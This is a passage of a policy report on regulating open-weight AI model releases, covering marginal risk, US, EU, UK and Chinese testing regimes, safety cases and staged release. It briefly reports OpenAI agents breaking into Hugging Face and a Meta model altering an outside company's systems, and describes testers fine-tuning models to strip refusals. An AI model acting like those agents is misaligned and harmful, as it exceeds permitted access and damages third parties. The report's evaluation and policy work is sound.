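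Competition could make the increases larger. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Even so, an open release could add risk indirectly if it led closed-model developers to weaken their safeguards.

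### Possible limits on the total

One solution is to compare every release with the technology available on a fixed date, such as the end of 2023. If the limit is 50% more harm than there would be with that technology, the first four releases in the example pass and the fifth doesn't, because it would bring the increase to 61%.

A fixed date prevents the baseline from creeping upwards, but once the models already available have pushed the total over the limit, the rule would block the June model even though it adds nothing. Blocking it wouldn't bring the total back down. A fixed baseline is therefore better for showing that the overall situation has become dangerous than for deciding which new release to stop.

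The comparison also gets harder each year. Researchers can limit a control group to the tools of 2023, but search engines and everyday software change, and attackers' habits change with them. Eventually, the experiment will test conditions that no real attacker faces.

A ceiling on total risk avoids the need to reconstruct the past. If the government sets a limit of $20 million a year, the first seven releases pass and the eighth doesn't, since it would bring the total to $21.4 million. If hospitals buy better backups and their losses fall, more releases can pass. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues for such limits, warning that risk can keep rising if nobody has defined how much is tolerable.

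Few companies have defined how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored almost all of the companies it examined below 10% for setting a risk tolerance. The AI company xAI set a misuse threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. But no company combined the severity of harm with its probability, so xAI's threshold doesn't show whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack would be acceptable.

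The bigger obstacle is estimating the total. In SaferAI's study of ransomware, human experts' estimate of the increase in harm could be more than ten times that of simulated experts. About 24 releases that each add 10% would raise the total tenfold, so an error of that size could hide years of such increases. A ceiling would also favour whoever publishes first. The first seven developers could use up the allowance on mediocre models and leave none for an eighth whose model would do more good.

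A third option is to allow no increase in risk at all. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the best existing ones. Ten releases under this rule would leave total risk unchanged, but the rule would block many useful models. A strict version would have blocked the release of gpt-oss's weights, for example, because OpenAI thought the release might add slightly to existing biological capabilities.

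The most practical approach is probably to assess each release by its marginal risk and check the total risk separately at regular intervals. Tse and colleagues similarly advise developers to review periodically whether accumulated capability gains call for a different release threshold. The check could use a fixed date, a ceiling or both, as long as the people doing it treat the results as rough. It would work only if somebody had the authority to respond to a bad result, because no single developer can reduce a risk that all of them created.

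### Whether open weights help defenders more

Better defences can also keep the total down. If defenders reduced it by about 9% after each release that added 10%, it would stay roughly the same. Supporters of open weights argue that the models themselves make this possible, since a hospital's technicians can use the same model as the gang to find and fix a flaw first. NTIA adds that defenders need access to attackers' tools to rehearse realistic attacks. But it notes that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, which limits how much open weights contribute.

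The best recent evidence for the argument comes from July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers. The institute, a US think tank, is campaigning for more American open-weight models, but its example still supports the argument well.

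The safeguards hindered defenders because attackers often make the same requests. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that looking for software flaws isn't necessarily misuse, which makes it hard for a company to decide whom to block. With an open-weight model, no company makes that decision, so both the defenders and the gang can use it.

A closed-model developer could also help a company like Hugging Face by checking its identity and giving its security team a version with fewer restrictions. Open weights would then have a smaller defensive benefit, mainly for defenders who can't get such access in time or can't send their data to an outside company.

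The June model adds little for defenders or attackers. The March model adds something for both, but attackers may gain more because the equivalent closed model's safeguards stopped the gangs three times out of four, while most hospitals could already pay to use that model for ordinary security work. The defenders who gain most are those the safeguards had also blocked, as happened to Hugging Face.

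How quickly defenders can fix flaws also matters. A gang needs only one flaw that works, while the hospital has to deal with all of them. After finding a flaw in a scanner, staff may have to wait for the manufacturer to issue an update, then test it and find a time when they can switch the scanner off. Tse and colleagues, who favour open release under suitable conditions, accept that it lowers overall risk only if defences improve faster than open models' abilities and attackers' access to them.

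When Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk for software flaws as low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. That is more plausible for a large software company than for a small hospital with two technicians. The assumption doesn't apply to fake sexual images, because the victims have nothing to patch. Many of the models that make these images run on a phone or laptop, so the main defence is to get websites to remove the images after somebody posts them.

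## What governments may require before and after an open release

An estimate of marginal risk can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. At present, the developer is usually the one to act, because none of the four governments in the table is known to require companies to get permission before publishing a model's weights.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
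| Who tests models? | CAISI and security agencies | The EU AI Office | UK AISI | Regulators, mainly for public services |
| Must developers cooperate? | No | Yes | No | Yes, for public services |
| Can the government stop a release? | No general power | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't have to wait for approval | No | It can block a public service, but has no clear rule for weights |

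### The American order on frontier models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lets developers choose between an open and a closed release. It has a section on encouraging open models, as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points out. The plan also assigned CAISI to test leading American models for national-security risks, together with their developers, and to assess models from rival countries, but gave it no power to make a developer hand over a model. Some of the work on foreign models has little to do with misuse. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Commerce Department was to study whether Chinese models censored their answers or repeated Communist Party talking points.

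Trump set up a separate process in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

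A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. The government helps choose those partners, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

All of this is voluntary. Trump explicitly ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval step, so a developer can decline to take part, or can take part and then publish a model that alarmed the testers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could leave gaps if major developers don't join, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find problems.

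The definition is narrow because the classified test measures only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave novices excellent advice on growing viruses wouldn't qualify. CAISI could still test that model if it had an agreement with the developer.

The administration has gone further with at least one closed model. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Such an order would achieve little once a developer had published the weights.

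### A framework that leaves out open models

The White House showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. A clause also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release.

During the review, the developer would limit which employees could use the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who had access. The developer of an open-weight model could do the same, because the weights are secret until it publishes them. There is therefore no technical reason to exempt these models from the review, and testing before release matters most for them.

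Officials' public explanations don't fully account for the decision. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). His objection to regulation applies to compulsory rules, but this scheme was voluntary.

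A better reason applies to Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. The framework depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government, and Chinese developers have little to gain from joining. That reason doesn't apply to Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, whose chief executive had met Trump the week before.

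Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells closed models and would benefit if its open competitors had to wait for a review. That is a reason to judge the proposal by its likely effects on misuse rather than by who supports it, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

The exclusion of open models may not last. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) described them as exempt "at least for now", and Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering a wider framework. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the administration was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

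Even with such a change, the threshold would be difficult to set. If "frontier-level" means as good as the best closed model, an open-weight model four months behind would never qualify, however dangerous it was. Setting the threshold at a fixed level of hacking ability would avoid this problem, but the government would have to decide whether to keep reviewing models once many others had passed it.

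Outsiders can't tell whether the White House has made the change. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covered. Defenders of the secrecy told Mitchell that national security was at stake and that the document was still evolving.

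Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that the government might need to classify the test itself but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. This seems right, because publishing the test questions could help a developer train its model to pass or fail them, but developers need to know the rules to decide whether to take part. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has requested a copy under the freedom of information law.

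On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a separate one-page accord on safety controls. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal checks, an outside audit and a review by each board. The internal checks include monitoring models during training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Nvidia can monitor a model while training it, but can't see what people do with the published weights on their own machines.

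The accord is voluntary too. Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, to coordinate policy and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027.

Congress could make testing compulsory, but hadn't done so by the start of December 2026. One bill, H.R. 6356, would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new draft of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The draft would override state AI laws only if they were less strict. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and have promised more oversight of AI companies, so the bills' prospects may improve in January.

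### CAISI's independence and budget

The June order gave the main decisions to security agencies and the Treasury. The Commerce Department, speaking for NIST, only had to be consulted, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that a new group would duplicate CAISI's work (Hindustan Times version). They saw the instruction to stop publishing assessments as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. In May, White House officials had also told CAISI to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

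CAISI nevertheless published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, its joint results for Kimi K3 in July and August, and its findings on GLM-5.3 in September. All three are Chinese open-weight models. This pattern would suit an administration that wanted to publicise the dangers of Chinese models and keep quiet about those of American ones, but three reports are too few to show that it was deliberate. In November, the Associated Press said the centre had stopped publishing research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

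The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the White House forced out a former Anthropic researcher within days of his appointment to the post. Some officials attributed this to the White House's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which limits how thoroughly it can test open-weight models. OpenAI assumed a computing budget of at least $1 million for an attack on gpt-oss. Spending $1 million to attack one model would use a tenth of CAISI's yearly budget, but just over 1% of UK AISI's.

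Critics of the informal reporting to the White House worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. Political pressure could also lead officials to exaggerate the danger of a Chinese open-weight model to discourage American companies from using it, or to play down the danger of an American one they want the world to adopt.

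Others argue that working more closely with the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a tiny centre without influence can't do much with its independence. But by November there was no sign of extra money. A larger budget also wouldn't satisfy the critics, who would want to see CAISI publish a result that embarrassed the administration or an American company.

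OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. It might have selfish reasons, such as preferring a civilian body it knows to security officials who might slow down its releases, but it would also benefit from competent testers, as would everyone else. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, said it is unclear what government testing is for if companies set up internal evaluators and hire external ones. For open-weight models, a fairly good answer is that CAISI can test any model it can download, including those from developers that would never hire an American auditor.

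### Europe's partial exemption

In the EU, a developer that publishes its weights under an open licence can avoid some paperwork, but not the rules for the most dangerous models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. Open-source developers can be exempt from some of these requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

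The exemption ends if a model has "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm. Under the AI Act, regulators presume this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. The developer then has to evaluate the model, let testers attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. Developers have to consider risks including cyber-attacks and chemical and biological incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

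A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, shows developers how they can meet these requirements. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models. They agree to put as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker would. For an open-weight model, that should include testing a version that doesn't refuse requests.

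Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. They also don't have to protect a model less capable than one anyone can already download. This is marginal-risk reasoning, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one.

The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the market, but they don't have to wait for the office to approve the report. An open-weight developer could therefore submit a poor report and publish the weights the same day, before the office had read it.

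The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, evaluate the model, and order corrective measures (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

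OpenAI could obey a recall of GPT-6 Astra by blocking European customers, but if Mistral withdrew an open-weight model, the hospital gang's copy would still work. The threat of a fine might do more good before the release, by making the developer test more carefully.

These rules mostly don't apply to people who modify a model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating them as developers only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone who did only that wouldn't count as a developer.

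The European Commission sent its first formal demands for information under the EU AI Act on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security and outside evaluations, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. The Commission therefore has legal powers over Chinese developers that CAISI lacks, although fining a company with no staff or income in Europe could be difficult.

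The Commission may struggle to use these powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers came into force (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

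### Testing without a frontier law in Britain and China

The UK has no frontier AI law that lets ministers require a test or delay a release, so UK AISI relies on agreements to see models early.

UK AISI and CAISI published the first results of their joint test of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights. This gave defenders a little notice and Moonshot a chance to reconsider, but neither institute had the legal power to delay the release.

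In September 2025, a national standards committee and other bodies in China published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, official guidance that isn't binding. It warns that flaws in an open model can spread to the products people build on it, and that criminals could use open models to make malicious ones.

China's compulsory checks apply mainly to services. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of this testing concerns illegal or politically forbidden content. The rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering a service to the public in China, so they are poorly suited to open-weight models.

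The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has run tests more like UK AISI's. In July 2025 it reported on the risks of recent Chinese and American models, including in cyber and biology, and found that none had crossed its "red lines", the most serious thresholds. That result is too old to be reassuring about GLM-5.3. The laboratory isn't a regulator, so it can advise a Chinese developer to keep its weights closed but can't require it to.

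### What can still be done after release

A government cannot take back the hospital gang's copy of a model, but it can refuse to use the model, make it harder for others to run, and help the hospital defend itself.

Public bodies can use procurement rules to keep a model off their own and their contractors' computers. This protects them if the model has hidden flaws or gives bad advice, but it doesn't stop a gang from using the model. It also has a limited effect on private companies, many of which already use Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a November congressional report on this. In August, 60% of the American text sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Their total use is unknown because OpenRouter has no record of companies that run the models privately.

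The congressional report warned that ordinary security tests might not detect problems in Chinese models. Uren points out that this is probably true of any AI system and that sensible companies take precautions wherever a model comes from. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, said it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the model's files. Uren thinks the best answer to dependence on China is to develop good American open-weight models. That could make American companies safer from foreign interference, but it wouldn't reduce misuse, since criminals could download the American models too.

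Regulating the companies that host models is more useful. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. A rule aimed at misuse could instead require hosts to check their customers' identities and watch for attacks, which would restore some system-level safeguards.

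Such a rule would work best for the largest models, which most gangs could run only on a rented server. But some gangs could find a host in a country without the rule, or use a smaller model on their own computers. Governments could also press download sites to remove a dangerous model, which would slow casual users more than determined ones.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Authorities can enforce the ban against a company that offers such a system without showing that the underlying model is dangerous in general. The ban will be harder to enforce against an anonymous person running an image model on a home computer.

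Ordinary criminal law still applies. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter some gangs, but it is less likely to deter those in countries that won't arrest them.

Warnings help only if they give defenders information they can act on. For example, American agencies considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. Such an advisory might influence which model a hospital installs, but it wouldn't identify which of the hospital's machines a gang could now break into.

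The June order includes a more useful measure, a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies look for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. Trump also told agencies to help small organisations such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. For several months, this could give a hospital a stronger model than a criminal gang has. The hospital would still need staff to use the model and install the fixes. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget, and that gathering so much sensitive information in one place could attract hackers.

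Export controls have little effect on weights that are already public, because US export rules generally don't cover published information. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

American officials have also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and about a year and a half later CAISI itself downloaded the company's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. This suggests that a listing does not effectively cut off American access to a developer's models, although Axios describes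 it that way.

Controls on chips may instead affect models that don't exist yet. The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries. According to Lau and colleagues, Congress was also considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them. Policy had recently been much looser, and by May the department had approved the sale of 75,000 chips to Alibaba, which develops the open-weight Qwen models, although none had shipped.

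If chip controls work, they will slow all Chinese developers, including those that don't publish their weights. The effect could also take a long time to appear. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came from further training of an existing base model, which probably took far fewer chips than training a new one.

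## Turning test results into advice on a release

Developers don't need approval from any of these governments to release a model's weights, so a public evaluator's findings matter only if they change what somebody else does. Before release, the developer decides whether to publish the weights, keep them closed or widen access gradually. After release, it can offer a safer replacement and hope that people switch, but most of the useful decisions then belong to the companies that host the model, the governments that warn hospitals and the hospitals that patch their software.

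The UK government says UK AISI's findings inform day-to-day work with AI companies and national security partners, and help companies decide how to deploy their models. But nobody has settled what should happen after a bad result. UK AISI and NTIA have both recognised that withholding weights is a strong safeguard, yet Zhang finds it unclear how a worrying test result would lead to that step.

### The safety case

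A government could ask a developer for a **safety case**, which UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* defines as a clear, assessable argument that a system is safe in a given context. The nuclear, railway and aviation industries already use safety cases. To write one, the developer starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test.

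*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could work for hacking. To argue that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, the developer picks the easiest attacks that could do serious harm, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In one example, somebody with technical training but no security experience exploits flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then has to show, using scores on hacking exercises, that this person still can't perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice when helped by the model.

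The developer has to write down the assumption behind each step in this argument, for example that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also ask for "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. For an open-weight model, an obvious defeater is that the testers used a version that refuses requests. Listing these assumptions and defeaters lets a critic point to the exact step that fails instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe".

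The developer of a hosted model can argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm, that filters and monitoring would prevent it, or that the model reliably behaves well even though it could do harm. The last two arguments are very weak once users can modify the model, so the developer of an open-weight model has to show that every version an attacker could afford to make is incapable of causing the harm.

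This has become difficult too, now that the leading open-weight models are good at hacking. Their developers would have to make the weaker argument that a new model adds little to what attackers already have.

The safety case for an open-weight model also has to hold after release, arguably until better open-weight models have made the model irrelevant. Goemans and colleagues suggest dealing with unforeseen kinds of attack by watching for them after release, revising the safety case and responding. Since nobody can take an open-weight model offline, they say its safety case may need more foresight and a more future-proof risk model. For example, somebody might publish a much better scaffold a year later.

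Even a very good safety case can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave that to a separate judgement that also considers the model's benefits. They avoid a numerical limit on risk because nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model is below it. The review by Paskov and colleagues showed that most open-weight models lack the evidence a safety case needs.

### Three proposed rules

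Tse and colleagues would set the level of scrutiny by how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that matches them would go through standardised tests and come with shared safety guidance. One well below them would need only simplified tests and self-regulation by developers and their communities.

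This avoids spending money on the many models that add nothing new. But it could treat a dangerous model too leniently, as a "frontier-level" threshold could in the American review. The scheme also has no level for a model slightly behind, such as GLM-5.3.

Their framework handles danger more directly by sorting models into zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even from copies that other people have modified.
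- **Yellow:** the developer should release the model in stages or to selected users.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a "red line" in an area such as cyber or biology, and the developer should suspend the release.

Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add safeguards after release. The thresholds also depend on how well society can cope, so a model could be red this year and yellow next year if hospitals have repaired their systems. The zones are the better guide to whether to release the model. The comparison with closed models is mainly useful for deciding how much testing is worth paying for.

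Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose that developers should be allowed to open a model only as far as they can demonstrate safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a model is above a danger threshold but useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. In Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they add that the assessment should identify what further safeguards would make a release safe.

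Özcan and colleagues would keep a model closed if there is no safe way to release it, and they accept that this could eventually put some models out of reach for most of the world. That could happen soon if "demonstrated safety" means proof. As Zhang recounts, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and it expected such assurances to become difficult or impossible. A workable rule would therefore have to specify which tests are enough to demonstrate safety. Letting only approved researchers download a model still carries some of the danger of a public release, because a leak would be just as irreversible.

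The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade instead. Leading American developers want to cooperate against theft and **distillation**, which is training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one's answers. They worry that antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, might forbid this. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers directly contact researchers at other companies about security.

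Under the proposal, Congress would give these companies a safe harbour from antitrust liability. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Unlike CAISI's current agreements, this would give developers a concrete reason to submit open-weight models for testing.

The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. If a company has promised a model for June and the model fails its tests in May, the company, its customers and politicians who want an American alternative to Chinese models would all prefer that the evaluators pass it. The institute concedes that the range of suitable models may be narrow, because they must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

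### Opening a model in stages

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes several steps between keeping a model secret and offering it for public download. At each one, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. The table shows what evaluators could learn at each step.

| Stage | What evaluators can learn | What the developer can still do |
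|---|---|---|
| Selected testers and defenders use the model | Which software flaws it finds and who needs to fix them | Anything, including cancelling the release |
| Selected researchers and defenders fine-tune it or examine its weights | What it can do without refusals or with extra training | Withdraw access, at least to copies on its own servers |
| The public uses a monitored service | What people try to misuse it for and which attempts succeed | Block users, retrain the model or withdraw it |
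| Anyone can download the weights | What people build and share publicly | Publish warnings and a safer replacement |

Fine-tuning on the developer's servers is especially useful before an open release, because evaluators can see how much outside training changes the model while the developer can still cancel the release.

The public stage can reveal problems that earlier tests missed, but it doesn't reproduce conditions after the weights are released. The hospital gang knows that the company can watch its requests, so it may use the service only for harmless questions and wait until it can download the model to do the rest. A month without signs of misuse on a monitored service is therefore only weak evidence that criminals have no use for the model.

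Z.ai used a version of this process for GLM-5.3. Security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more people got access, and Z.ai published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also had a hosted stage before its weights came out, so CAISI and UK AISI had at most 11 days for their preliminary assessment. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence. A stage this short gives evaluators enough time to issue a warning, but hardly enough to test modified versions thoroughly.

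Problems can also take longer than that to become public. Tech Policy Press reports that a contractor's mistake during a test gave a Meta model access to the internet, and the model altered an outside company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after it had opened Muse Spark 1.1 to the public as a hosted service. Because Muse Spark 1.1 was hosted, Meta could still restrict it at that point. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and the article argues that publishing them does not justify less rigorous testing.

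Thinking Machines has also explained how it cleared its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, for release. It tested them internally, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. Even those versions were no more helpful than existing open-weight models for cyber-attacks or for biological and chemical weapons. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

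This is close to the safety case that an open-weight developer can still make. It includes a modified version and states the comparison. However, the company that wanted to publish also judged the evidence. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision or what should make it stop. Without those answers, a staged release can simply delay a release that the developer has already decided on.

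### Using the lag to prepare

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Evaluators test the best closed models to learn what attackers may soon be able to do with open-weight ones. Governments then warn the organisations at risk, which fix their systems before those open-weight models are released.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It gave a small group of trusted organisations early access through Project Glasswing so they could prepare. The weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos in hacking tests, were public by about the end of August, so the software makers in the group had more than four months to prepare. A small hospital outside the group benefited only once a supplier had released a fix and the hospital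 had installed it.

The lag is long enough only if it exceeds the sum of these delays. Suppose an institute needs one month to test a closed model and issue a warning, software makers need two months to write and release repairs, and hospitals need six weeks to install them. The total, four and a half months, is within the upper end of AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, but not the lower end. In 2025, when the lag was 6 to 10 months, it would have been within even the lower end.

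Governments can gain time by testing closed models before release, and an open-weight developer can add more time by holding back its weights. But the next lag may be shorter than the last, so it would be sensible for defenders to plan for a lag at or below the short end of the range.

Preparation is harder in biology because a software update can't stop a virus. Tse and colleagues mention compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA, and Özcan and colleagues want closer oversight of laboratory equipment and materials. Both measures would make an attack harder whatever model the attacker used. But if a government starts drafting such a law when a closed model's test results cause alarm, an equivalent open-weight model could easily come out before the law is finished.

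### One release from threat model to advice

Suppose a developer wants to publish a new model next week and asks a public institute for advice. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Threat model | 100 ransomware gangs without a skilled hacker each attack two small hospitals a year |
| Score as shipped | Finishes 8 of 100 runs on a cyber range |
| Score after modification | Finishes 45 of 100 runs |
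| Best open-weight model already available, modified the same way | Finishes 20 of 100 runs |
| Expected harm without the release | $12 million a year |
| Expected harm with the release | $16 million a year |
| Marginal risk | $4 million a year, with a plausible range of $0.8 million to $10 million |
| Advice | Keep the weights closed for three months, host the model and test it again |

In this threat model, the gangs have a 0.5 chance of getting into a network, a 0.8 chance of encrypting the files and a 0.5 chance of getting paid. The bottleneck is spreading from one machine to the rest. Each successful attack costs $1 million, so the yearly harm is $40 million (100 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $1 million) multiplied by the chance of spreading.

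As shipped, the new model refuses many of the range's steps and does worse than the older one. An institute that tested only this version would report that the release adds nothing. After the testers remove the refusals and give the model some extra training, it finishes more than twice as many runs as the older model.

**Marginal risk.** The institute asks experts what the scores mean for the gangs. They estimate a 0.3 chance of spreading with the older model and 0.4 with the new one. The expected harm is therefore $12 million a year without the release and $16 million with it. The institute also expects another company to publish an equally good model in about six months. If that is right, the release adds about $2 million of expected harm in total.

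**Uncertainty.** With 100 runs, the true success rate of the modified model is probably between 35% and 55%. The experts' estimates are a bigger source of uncertainty. They put the chance of spreading with the new model between 0.32 and 0.55, so the marginal risk could be anywhere from $0.8 million to $10 million a year. None of the experts knows how many new gangs the model might attract.

The institute recommends a hosted service for three months, with early access for companies that make hospital software. During that time, its staff will attack the model again with better tools and more training. If the model still finishes fewer than 60 of 100 runs, the developer should publish the weights. If it finishes more, the developer should wait and the institute should revise its estimate. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for either side to change it after seeing the results.

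The institute can defend its estimates, but it is up to the developer, or ministers if a law gave them the power, to decide whether the benefits to hospitals and researchers would justify $2 million of extra harm. If the developer publishes next week anyway, the institute can still tell hospitals which weaknesses the model exploited most often, so that they can address those first.

### Wrong clearances and wrong delays

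The institute can make a mistake by clearing a dangerous model or by delaying one that would have done little harm. A wrong clearance is permanent, but the developer can end a wrong delay at any time by publishing the model.

In the same invented example, suppose the model is much more useful than the testers thought. The chance of spreading rises to 0.6 and the number of gangs doubles, so the yearly harm is $48 million instead of $12 million. Over the six months before another company publishes an equally good model, the release adds $18 million in harm. Suppose also that a three-month delay costs $1 million in lost benefits, after subtracting the small harm a less dangerous model would do.

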